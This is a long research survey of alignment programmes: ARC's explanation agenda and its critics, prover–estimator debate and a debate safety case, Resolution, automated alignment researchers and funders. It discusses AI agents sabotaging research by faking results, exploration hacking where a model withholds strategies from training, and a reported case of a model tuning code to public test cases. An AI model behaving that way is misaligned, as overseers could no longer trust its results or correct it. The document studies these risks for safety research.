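David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that its plan could work. ARC supported him in writing down his reasons, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends what he wrote to readers.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was about what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American politics, not because of anything in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact about its training data. But if explanations may contain brute facts, one of them might be that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to. That would fit all the tests but explain nothing about deception. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could decide which brute facts to allow.

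A related problem, which he calls capacity allocation, is how to divide limited computing time among the things that need explaining. Suppose a model encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory connecting them. A process that rewards good explanations might rediscover Newton's law of gravity. It could use up all its computing time on such discoveries before it reached the part of the network that might contain a hidden plan to deceive people.

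Matolcsi also worries about explanations that refer to goals. Shoppers expect to find food on the shelves because competent staff have the job of stocking them, though few shoppers could describe the deliveries. Explanations in a world full of people and AI systems will need such shortcuts. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that has tampered with the camera.

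ARC's approach also has practical difficulties, because ARC wants to build its explanation throughout training, most of which teaches a language model to predict text. If a company were only adjusting a model it had trained two years earlier, the start of the record would be missing. Matolcsi thought ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

He also questions ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. A possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less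 committed to believing that it is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true. Matolcsi calls this an awkward foundation for an alignment plan.

He compares the whole effort to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The team studying tiny networks is laying bricks in Liverpool, while another team is planning the road in New York without knowing what the bridge will look like.

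### ARC's replies

Another ARC researcher answered in 2025 that the best case for the agenda rested on an intermediate goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher argued that such a theory would probably be useful for something even if the larger plan changed. Matolcsi replied that even this goal required an answer to the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing this with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem.

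A bolder reply came in 2026 from someone who had recently returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano. He said that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was dangerous because honesty could then count as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and accepts unexplained facts only about data from outside. Among those it prefers simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so any reasonable way of learning facts about the data would avoid it.

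He also thought that capacity allocation was no longer necessary. ARC now imagines a single explanation of the whole network, with roughly as many parameters as the network, built up during training to record the structure that training puts in. The estimator would handle the endless unstructured detail by calculating for longer when someone wanted a more precise answer. The explanation would have to cover something like gravity only if the network had learned it.

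He conceded part of the worry about goals. ARC's methods do not ensure that an aligned AI will succeed in making any AI it builds aligned, just as they do not ensure that it will succeed at any other task.

These answers are clearer than the ones Matolcsi had when he left, and easier to prove wrong. ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a chess program by calling the program's behaviour an empirical regularity. But the answers mostly move the difficulty into the assumption that a complete explanation of a trained network exists, is no larger than the network and takes no longer to find than the network took to train. Christiano accepted that the changes made the agenda look much more ambitious and put more of the difficulty in its early steps. In *Returning to ARC* he is very confident that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical.

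### Whether outsiders can assess the plan

Matolcsi also explains why ARC published so little about its plans. Soon after he joined, he volunteered to write public accounts of them, but he could never describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood them best. He kept putting the task off until he understood the plans better, and he never reached that point. He apologised for being a large part of the reason for the silence.

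Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, spent about three months at ARC on a work trial in 2024 and tried to find the strongest version of its ideas. He left thinking that logic and statistics were separate subjects, and that ARC had no good reason to expect one language to cover both. In 2025 he publicly withdrew part of this criticism after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him in a new way.

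The principle is easiest to see with circuits. Suppose a circuit takes 20 bits, returns five, and never returns 00000. If its outputs were random, the chance of this would be

(31/32)^1,048,576,

which is less than 1 in 10^14,000. A circuit that really does this must therefore have a reason, and the reason may be simple. Its last output might always be 1, for example. Some reasons are logical facts like this one, and others are statistical, such as a layer containing more gates that tend to output 1. A full account of why circuits have surprising properties would need both kinds. This persuaded Vaintrob that ARC had identified an interesting missing theory.

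He still expected the most ambitious versions to run into obstacles from cryptography and the limits of logic, and he did not think ARC had results exciting enough to show that the field was productive. He wanted more work on particular systems and less on universal questions.

Both men were capable, sympathetic and at ARC, yet neither could reliably reconstruct the argument. This strongly supports the complaint that outsiders can't assess ARC's plans, at least up to 2025. It doesn't show that the plans are bad, since Vaintrob's main objection rested partly on a misunderstanding. The matching sampling principle has since made ARC's work easier to assess, because anyone can check whether an algorithm beats sampling. ARC has also turned the random-network problem into a public contest.

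### Papers, predictions and odds

A count of papers is a poor way to judge a programme like this, because the work on random networks would count the same whether it led to a method for trained networks or went no further. Matolcsi thinks that if the ambitious plan fails, people should judge ARC's results by the ordinary standards of interpretability research and not think less of ARC for having had a plan. He gives ARC a decent chance of coming across a useful practical technique along the way.

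Predictions that could fail are more informative, and ARC's record on them is mixed. ARC's early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided its plan into three tasks. The post forecast significant progress within six months on two of them, a formal account of heuristic arguments and a way to check whether a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. "Significant progress" is vague, but the forecast looks far too optimistic. By the time Matolcsi left, ARC had deprioritized the general formal language, and in 2026 its researcher could not describe how to do the check.

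The forecasts in *Competing with sampling* did better. ARC reported in 2025 that it had a method and a sketch of a proof for random networks, and hoped to publish within months. The paper appeared in May 2026 and claimed that the method beat sampling, while the post had promised only to match it. The post also reported substantial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights. Solving this case would be a small first step beyond random networks, but the work appears unfinished, since ARC admitted in 2026 that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure.

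The remaining approach is to multiply the odds of success by its value. Take Christiano's figures in *Returning to ARC*, a 10% chance of success and a cut in takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%, and suppose for simplicity that the whole benefit comes from that 10% chance. Success must then be worth 4 percentage points, since

10% × 4 points = 0.4 points.

Matolcsi reports that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. He puts it at about zero. He admits this may sound overconfident, but he fears that with stakes this high, even a small probability added out of modesty would oblige him to go back to work there. A less extreme sceptic might say 0.1%, which would make ARC's work worth 0.004 points on the same assumption about the value of success.

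A more ordinary safety project might have an even chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points, an average reduction of 0.05 points. On Christiano's odds, ARC is eight times as valuable as this project, and on the sceptic's it is less than a tenth as valuable. The two would be equally valuable if ARC had a 1.25% chance of success. The disagreement is about ARC's chance of success, and the calculation can't settle it because nobody has a record of forecasting such things well enough to tell 0.1% from 10%.

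A good test could bring the two closer. Suppose ARC tries to explain some small trained networks, and a programme that will eventually succeed has an 80% chance of passing. If a programme that will eventually fail has a 20% chance of passing, a pass raises the sceptic's estimate of ARC's chance of success only from 0.1% to 0.4%, still below the break-even point. If the test is harder and a failing programme has only a 1% chance of passing, a pass raises the estimate to about 7%, and the sceptic should prefer ARC to the ordinary project. Failing the harder test would cut Christiano's estimate from 10% to about 2%, and he could still defend the work, but no longer as an exceptional opportunity.

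Matolcsi has described a test of the harder kind, saying he would be extremely impressed and surprised if ARC found one method that explained several small networks trained on different tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Success on only one task would impress him less, because the method might not carry over to others. ARC accepts that it can't yet do this even for the simplest trained networks and says that doing so would be a huge milestone.

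Chess would be a harder test. Modern chess programs use a fairly small network to judge positions. ARC would first have to estimate White's chance of winning when both sides play at random, and do so more accurately than it could by playing out games. It would then have to explain why the network's judgements match the results. One estimate from ARC's side is that the chess problem would take about half the work of explaining a language model.

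Christiano thinks a failure of ARC's present bet might show within 6 to 12 months, a period that will end by about the autumn of 2027. Outsiders could hold him to this estimate more easily if he named the trained networks that ARC should be able to explain by then.

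## Programmes that combine theory and experiment

ARC is trying to explain networks that have already been trained. Another group of theorists, several of whom worked at UK AISI in 2025, has a more modest aim. They prove that a training method would produce good behaviour under ideal conditions, use such proofs to decide which methods are worth testing, and then try to measure how far real training falls short of those conditions.

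They are looking for asymptotic guarantees. For example, suppose a gambler faces two slot machines that pay out 60% and 50% of the time. He tries each one n times and keeps the one that paid more often. A standard bound puts his chance of keeping the worse machine at no more than e^(−n/200). The bound is 0.7% when n is 1,000. When n is 100, it is a useless 61%, though the true chance is about 8%.

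The guarantee covers anyone who follows this rule on machines whose odds stay fixed, but a particular gambler can't use it to check whether he has ended up with the better machine. A certificate for an image classifier, by contrast, concerns one finished network and holds however the developers trained it. Asymptotic guarantees for AI are about the training method, so nobody has to interpret the weights, but developers do have to show that training went roughly as the theorem assumes.

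### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research inside a company. They consider the risk that the agent commits sabotage, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

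They would train the agent by having two copies debate whether its answers are correct. The argument that it is safe has four parts:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the agent works keeps that share from growing much.
4. In this setting, a small share of errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

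The second claim needs an indirect argument, because people can't check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that lays out every argument and counterargument and has a human judge assess each line of debate. This process would be far too large to run in practice. The indirect argument therefore needs a theorem showing that debate gives nearly the same answers as the process, and a separate argument that the process would usually be right.

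The fourth claim is harder to support than it looks, because a low average error rate does not rule out sabotage. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors were independent, only about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues also want repeated debates to approve the final paper before anyone uses it, and this check would matter more than the error rate against such an agent.

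*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after developers have built them. In safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because it prescribes how to train the agent and where to run it.

### Prover–estimator debate

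The sketch relied on a then-unpublished theorem, which appeared a month later in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposed a way around the obfuscated arguments that Barnes had found in her experiments.

Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a debater called Alice claims that it is prime. She and her opponent, Bob, can use a quick test to learn that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. In the older form of debate, Bob has to pick the range where she is wrong. Nobody knows how to find that range in a reasonable time, so Alice usually wins.

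The new protocol gives Bob an easier job:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
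5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until what remains is small enough for a person to judge.

In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, and together they still imply that the number isn't prime. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 if that subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Unless she knows where the factor is, her average gain is

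0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to be as uncertain about its location as Alice is.

This creates a problem for an honest Alice, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, which means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study is wrong 25% of the time and the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because one wrong step invalidates it.

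Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d rounds of subclaims. An honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims and whose argument is stable earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Against any other Alice there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as we like if Bob gets enough computing power. Lying therefore costs Alice money on average. If both debaters play almost as well as possible, with Bob responding to Alice's strategy, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

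If the argument is unstable, a correct answer may lose, but a wrong one still can't win on average. The protocol is therefore less useful for mathematics than for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

The theorem requires more than the phrase "almost as well as possible" suggests. For ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 1%, it guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if stability and Alice's ability to answer her subclaims each fail on at most one question in about 400,000. The limit on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^27 for thirty studies of a drug. It is largest for arguments that combine many pieces of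 evidence, as stable arguments tend to do. A better proof might shrink it, since nobody has shown that Bob must be so big.

Even with a smaller limit, the theorem would show only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs him using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it.

The theorem's history supports the earlier advice to expect mistakes in proofs. The first version had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, according to a footnote in the July 2026 version.

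### Which assumptions experiments can test

Theorems like this are useful to experimenters because they state which conditions have to hold. Some of those conditions are much easier to test than others.

| What the argument needs | What researchers can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training comes close to the best play | Whether further training still improves either debater | Whether training has settled on a poor strategy |
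| The agent doesn't hold back good strategies | Whether a detection method works on models trained to hold back | Whether a more capable model would hold back differently |
| Judges make few systematic errors | How often judges are right in fields with known answers, such as mathematics | Their errors on questions with no known answer |
| Arguments are stable | How often small changes to the probabilities reverse a conclusion | Which important questions have only unstable arguments |
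| A few errors can't do serious harm | Whether people can sabotage research in the same setting | Methods of sabotage that people would not think of |

The agent may engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. In principle, developers could tell whether training had worked by comparing Alice's average payoff with the payoff that the theorem predicts for an honest Alice. But this check depends on Bob playing well, because if he chose not to catch her dishonesty, her payoff would still suggest that training had worked.

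Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. Their ideas include sampling many attempts from a weaker model that developers trust, to see how much extra reward a wider search finds, and using explanations of the kind ARC is looking for. They hope this will be easier than detecting deception in general, because researchers can measure missed reward without defining deception. That seems right, as long as the reward is sound.

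The soundness of the reward depends on the judges. Random errors cancel out over many debates, but a shared bias doesn't, and the agent can learn to exploit it. The developers would also use a model to simulate human judges, which adds another system that might mislead them. Even perfect judges would miss some tricks. Alice could define a word one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and the judges wouldn't notice because they see only the last subclaim. Some true answers may also be hard to defend in a chain of subclaims. Buhl and colleagues mention research taste as a likely case, which is a problem because the agent's job is research.

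Experiments on debate have so far been only mildly encouraging. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges couldn't. This improvement hasn't carried over to cases where debaters and judges have much the same information, and most experiments used short debates on a single reading-comprehension dataset.

Researchers can use the theory to design better experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the two debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and training Bob several times for each change to Alice. Researchers can compare this version with ordinary debate on the same questions and see which fails more often against obfuscated arguments. A failure would also be informative, because it would direct attention to stability or the training process. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument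 for safety along these lines.

### Resolution's portfolio

On 10 June 2026, Irving, Pfau and others announced plans to do this work on a larger scale at a non-profit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years. Irving leads the organisation, and several research directors under him will choose their own topics and hire their own people.

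Resolution complains that AI companies leave promising routes unexplored, mainly theoretical ideas and experiments based on them. It gives no figures for how the companies divide their effort, and Google DeepMind employs two people who co-wrote the prover–estimator paper, so the companies don't ignore theory altogether. Resolution's own theorems will rest on simplifying assumptions about training, so it doesn't promise guarantees about neural networks.

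Resolution's main bets include debate and related methods, learning theory, ARC-style heuristic arguments, game theory, and the study of "personas", the patterns that run through a model's behaviour. It hopes that partial success in one area will fill gaps in another. For example, the debate theorem describes what happens if training reaches good play, and learning theory might show whether training can reach it. Learning theory might also show when in training a small intervention has a large effect, and debate could show which behaviour to reward at that point. Resolution argues that if separate organisations exchanged ideas only every six months, they would have few chances to find such combinations before superintelligence arrived.

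Resolution says it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to work. If five approaches each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would succeed. But if all five depended on the same assumption, for instance that training can reach the behaviour the theorems describe, that chance could be as low as 10%. Putting everyone in one building helps researchers share ideas, but may also lead them to adopt the same assumptions. Resolution recognises this risk and hopes that independent directors will reduce it.

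Readers of the announcement were mostly supportive. One called the agenda promising but asked Resolution to add research on what a powerful AI should be aligned to, since the answer affects everything else. ARC's researcher had called the same question the most neglected part of ARC's plan. Resolution itself raises the more practical objection that experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so a large new employer may take them from other groups. Resolution doesn't plan to train beginners to replace them.

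Clark welcomed the new organisation even though his company is among those it criticises. He thinks that companies can manage today's failures because they have learned to watch for them, but that people will need better methods once AI systems build large parts of their successors.

### How automation changes the argument

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from having AI systems do the research. It argues for combining this with theory because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Agents can generate far more ideas than people can examine, and theory gives people a second way to reject bad ones.

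A rough calculation shows how much a second check could matter. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. About 58 ideas survive, and only 15% of them are good. A theoretical check with the same error rates but independent errors would leave about 11 ideas, 77% of them good. If it made the same errors as the experiment, it would remove none of the remaining bad ideas.

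Others can argue that automation favours experiments, because agents can run thousands of them and score the results on a benchmark. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner described in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models.

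Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor and posted the result where the others could build on it. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Moving from 60% to 90% therefore counts as 0.75. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that gained 0.75 on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scored zero. Other copies of Claude read the code to catch cheating, and the agents never saw the final benchmark.

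The agents' top methods beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on each. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point didn't help them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors, while the researchers earned $150.

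Chen and colleagues point out two ways the comparison with people is unfair. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. The results on unseen tests are more convincing.

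Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already exist, unlike problems such as ELK, where nobody can easily check the answer. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains didn't carry over to new tests. So a person still has to decide what to measure and build enough different measures of it, and those tasks are much of the work that requires research taste.

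ARC has tried to create the same conditions for theoretical work. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a site that runs AI competitions, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve ARC's algorithms for estimating the average output of random networks. Anyone can check an entry by comparing its estimates with averages over many samples.

One entrant reported that language models did almost all of his research, including generating the ideas. At one point the score suddenly improved, and a second model found that the first had tuned the program to the public test cases. After he banned this, another model began creating its own test cases, perhaps for a legitimate reason, and he had to restrict that too.

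He also published a list, written by Claude, of 69 failed ideas, with a warning about some of the verdicts. Several automated checks had averaged three noisy runs and treated all the remaining error as bias, although it still included a third of the noise. As a result, at least one method with no measurable bias was rejected. According to the same account, his best purely analytic methods for 32-layer networks had about 17 times the error of his entry, which relied mainly on sampling. The figure needs checking, but it fits ARC's finding that its method gets worse with depth.

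Pure mathematics also gives theorists some encouragement. Resolution cites the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which AI models recently disproved. People helped develop the systems behind such successes, but the systems then worked through a large set of well-defined problems on their own. Resolution expects automated alignment research to begin more like ordinary programming with AI agents, in which people and machines take turns building something large. Someone still has to choose what to prove, and checking a proof about "harm" by computer doesn't show whether the definition of harm is a good one.

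*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) warns about this gap. It argues that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone, because alignment includes many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Resolution takes the warning seriously. In its original announcement, it said that automated alignment research must be possible if human-level AI is, and in a later version it added that such research might not be possible before the AI systems became misaligned.

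*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that similar problems could also slow the automation of capabilities research. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a misled capabilities researcher can usually run the system and see that it doesn't work.

### What the middle position concedes

People who combine theory and experiment accept that their theorems won't describe the networks in use. Resolution says its theories will be simplified, so further tests could add confidence even after a formal proof. These researchers also settle for results that hold on average. Under Christiano's routine, exploration hacking would be a plausible story of failure, which is enough to rule out the debate scheme as it stands. Buhl and colleagues also recognise this possible failure, but they keep the scheme and treat exploration hacking as something to measure and reduce.

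That concedes a lot to experimenters, and it limits where anyone could use the results. The debate sketch covers only settings in which a few errors do little harm. For more dangerous settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest using debates to assess many possible actions before the agent takes one, but they say this would not be enough alone.

Researchers who combine theory and experiment agree with theorists that a good test record can't justify confidence where people can't judge the answers, and that someone has to argue for a training method before the results are in. An experimenter might reply that if the assumptions never quite hold, developers will depend on tests anyway, and the theorem may only make them feel safer. The debate work partly answers this objection, because without it few people would have thought to measure the stability of arguments. But a theorem that allows its conditions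 to fail on at most one question in 400,000 gives little reassurance about real training. A theorem that tolerated much larger departures would be more useful, even if it guaranteed fewer correct answers.

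## How funders and AI companies have divided their support

Alignment researchers outside the AI companies depend on a handful of funders, so a few people largely decide how many can work on theory. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2021 and 2022 it spent far more on experiments with neural networks than on theory. In 2026 it gave $160 million to Resolution, which combines the two. The British government has also become a large funder, first through ARIA and then through UK AISI.

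The table lists the main grants and programmes since 2020. It shows what funders announced, which may differ from what recipients have spent.

| Date | Funder | Recipient or programme | Amount | Kind of work | Stated reason or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years | Mainly theory | General support for work on AI risk |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | $9.42 million in four grants | Mainly experiments | Understand alignment and make progress on it |
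| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $265,000 | Theory | General support |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Projects from its 2021 request | $16.6 million | Experiments on neural networks | Make it easier to build systems with objectives people can be sure of |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | ARC | $1.25 million, returned | Theory | ARC gave the money up after FTX collapsed |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | $10.7 million over 18 months | Mainly experiments | Align advanced AI with human interests |
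| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $1.25 million over two years | Theory | Find methods that suit existing systems and scale to later ones |
| After August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | $5.3 million | Mainly experiments | Align advanced AI with human interests |
| 2024 | ARIA | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Formal methods | Show AI doing useful work under mathematical guarantees |
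| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Technical safety request | About $40 million planned | Mainly experiments, two theoretical topics | Prepare for AI that pursues the wrong goals |
| June 2025 | ARIA | Machine-learning phase of Safeguarded AI | £18 million of the £59 million, cancelled | Building AI that uses formal tools | Adapt frontier AI to the programme's workflow |
| From 2025 | UK AISI and partners | The Alignment Project | Over £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI | Theory and experiments | Support independent alignment research |
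| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million | Theory and experiments | Widen the field, by Resolution's account |

### Open Philanthropy's choices

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that used deep learning systems, which are large neural networks. Applicants could propose to measure risks, improve human feedback, study networks' internals, or make models truthful and honest. They could ask for up to $1 million over two years, and grantees had to report their progress every six months.

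In explaining the request, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal said they wanted research that would make it easier to build powerful systems whose objectives people could be highly certain about. They feared deceptive alignment, among other failures, and it also worries Christiano. The funder and the theorists therefore agreed about much of the danger but not about how to study it. An applicant with no experiments to run on neural networks would have struggled to fit any of the request's four directions.

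Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists 24 recipients in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Nearly all are at universities, and the grants total $16.6 million, an average of about $690,000 if the list is complete. Fifteen recipients worked on human feedback or on truthful and honest AI, and six worked on interpretability. Open Philanthropy's page of the same name gives an earlier total of $14.5 million. Good Ventures updated its figure in May 2025, so any sum of alignment spending will depend on which figure is included.

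Open Philanthropy gave far more to Redwood Research, which worked mainly on experiments, than to ARC. It gave Redwood $9.42 million in 2021, when Redwood was new, $10.7 million in August 2022 for the next 18 months, and later another $5.3 million. ARC's two grants on Open Philanthropy's list total about $1.5 million. Counting only the larger 2022 grants, Redwood received about $7.1 million a year, more than eleven times ARC's $625,000.

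This may reflect ARC's tiny size rather than a verdict against theory. Christiano was its only researcher when he published *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021). A few days later, in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, he guessed that he would hire about two researchers that year and then double the staff every year or two. Asked how to improve funding for alignment research, he liked the idea of a market in which donors buy credit for good results, but he doubted that coordination between funders was a hard enough problem to justify building one. A lack of money doesn't seem to have limited his plans.

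Open Philanthropy said it gave ARC $1.25 million because ARC focused on techniques that developers could add to existing machine-learning systems and that would still work on later ones. Christiano also described this theoretical work in terms of its practical promise, writing in 2021 that he hoped to find an algorithm that companies could adopt straight away.

ARC had received the same amount earlier in 2022 from the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and ARC announced that it would return the money, which it said morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* dates the Open Philanthropy grant to the same month. The timing and the identical sum suggest that Open Philanthropy wanted to replace the FTX money, though it described the grant only as general support.

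Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI is the clearest case of a funder paying for theory that it found hard to judge. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy recalls that it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than the alternatives, and it found the technical quality of the research hard to evaluate. It still gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, spread over three years. In 2020 it gave $7.7 million, an amount that a committee set by combining its members' judgements. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the rest of a 2019 grant to cover about 60% of its budget for two years. Before the first of those years was over, MIRI reported that its main research push had largely failed.

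Open Philanthropy made its next big request for technical work in early 2025 because, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. It listed 21 research areas and asked applicants only for a 300-word expression of interest to start.

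Two of the 21 areas belonged to a group called "Trust from first principles". One was estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, as Wu and Hilton had tried to do at ARC. The other was the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that make training produce one kind of model when several would score equally well. Shlegeris's question of how often training produces a misaligned model is partly a question about these biases.

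Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, marks the funder's favourite topics with a star. These include jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and models that pretend to be aligned, all of which researchers study mainly by experiment. On a generous count, theorists might have applied for money in four of the 21 areas, including clarifying the risks of powerful AI and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. This count doesn't show how the money was divided, since a funder might spend a quarter of its budget on one topic and nothing on another.

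A later list of Open Philanthropy's grants includes one to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, but doesn't give the amount. The larger change was the $160 million grant to Resolution, which is four times what the funder had planned to spend through the 2025 request and more than 100 times its two grants to ARC. Resolution also runs experiments, so not all of the money is for theory. Still, the grant counts against the argument, based on figures for 2022, that large funders won't pay for theory.

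### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI began in 2024 with £59 million, about $79 million at the exchange rate OpenAI later used for its own grant. Its first director was David Dalrymple, who helped develop the guaranteed-safe-AI proposal. He divided the programme into three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for modelling a system and checking proofs about it, a machine-learning team would adapt frontier AI to use those tools, and other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The general-purpose AI would stay in a secure facility, and customers would get only narrower products with guarantees.

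On 25 June 2025 ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning part, a single award of £18 million, just under a third of the whole budget. ARIA was in effect trying to found a small and unusually careful AI laboratory. It wanted a British non-profit with excellent computer security and a board whose only duty was to make decisions about the technology in humanity's interest. A company or university could not host the work itself, but it could set up an affiliated non-profit. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources. They could spend up to ten pages on the technical plan and 40 on how they would run the organisation.

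ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. The last four or five frontier models had each been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities he had wanted the new team to develop. He told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and its chief executive agreed.

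ARIA next changed the applications part, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and turning to cybersecurity. The first-round projects continued. Dalrymple's team had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. This made sense if developers might keep the most dangerous systems off the open market, but ARIA concluded that progress had disproved that hypothesis.

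Dalrymple then became technical advisor to the programme, and Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director. ARIA did not change the tool-building teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

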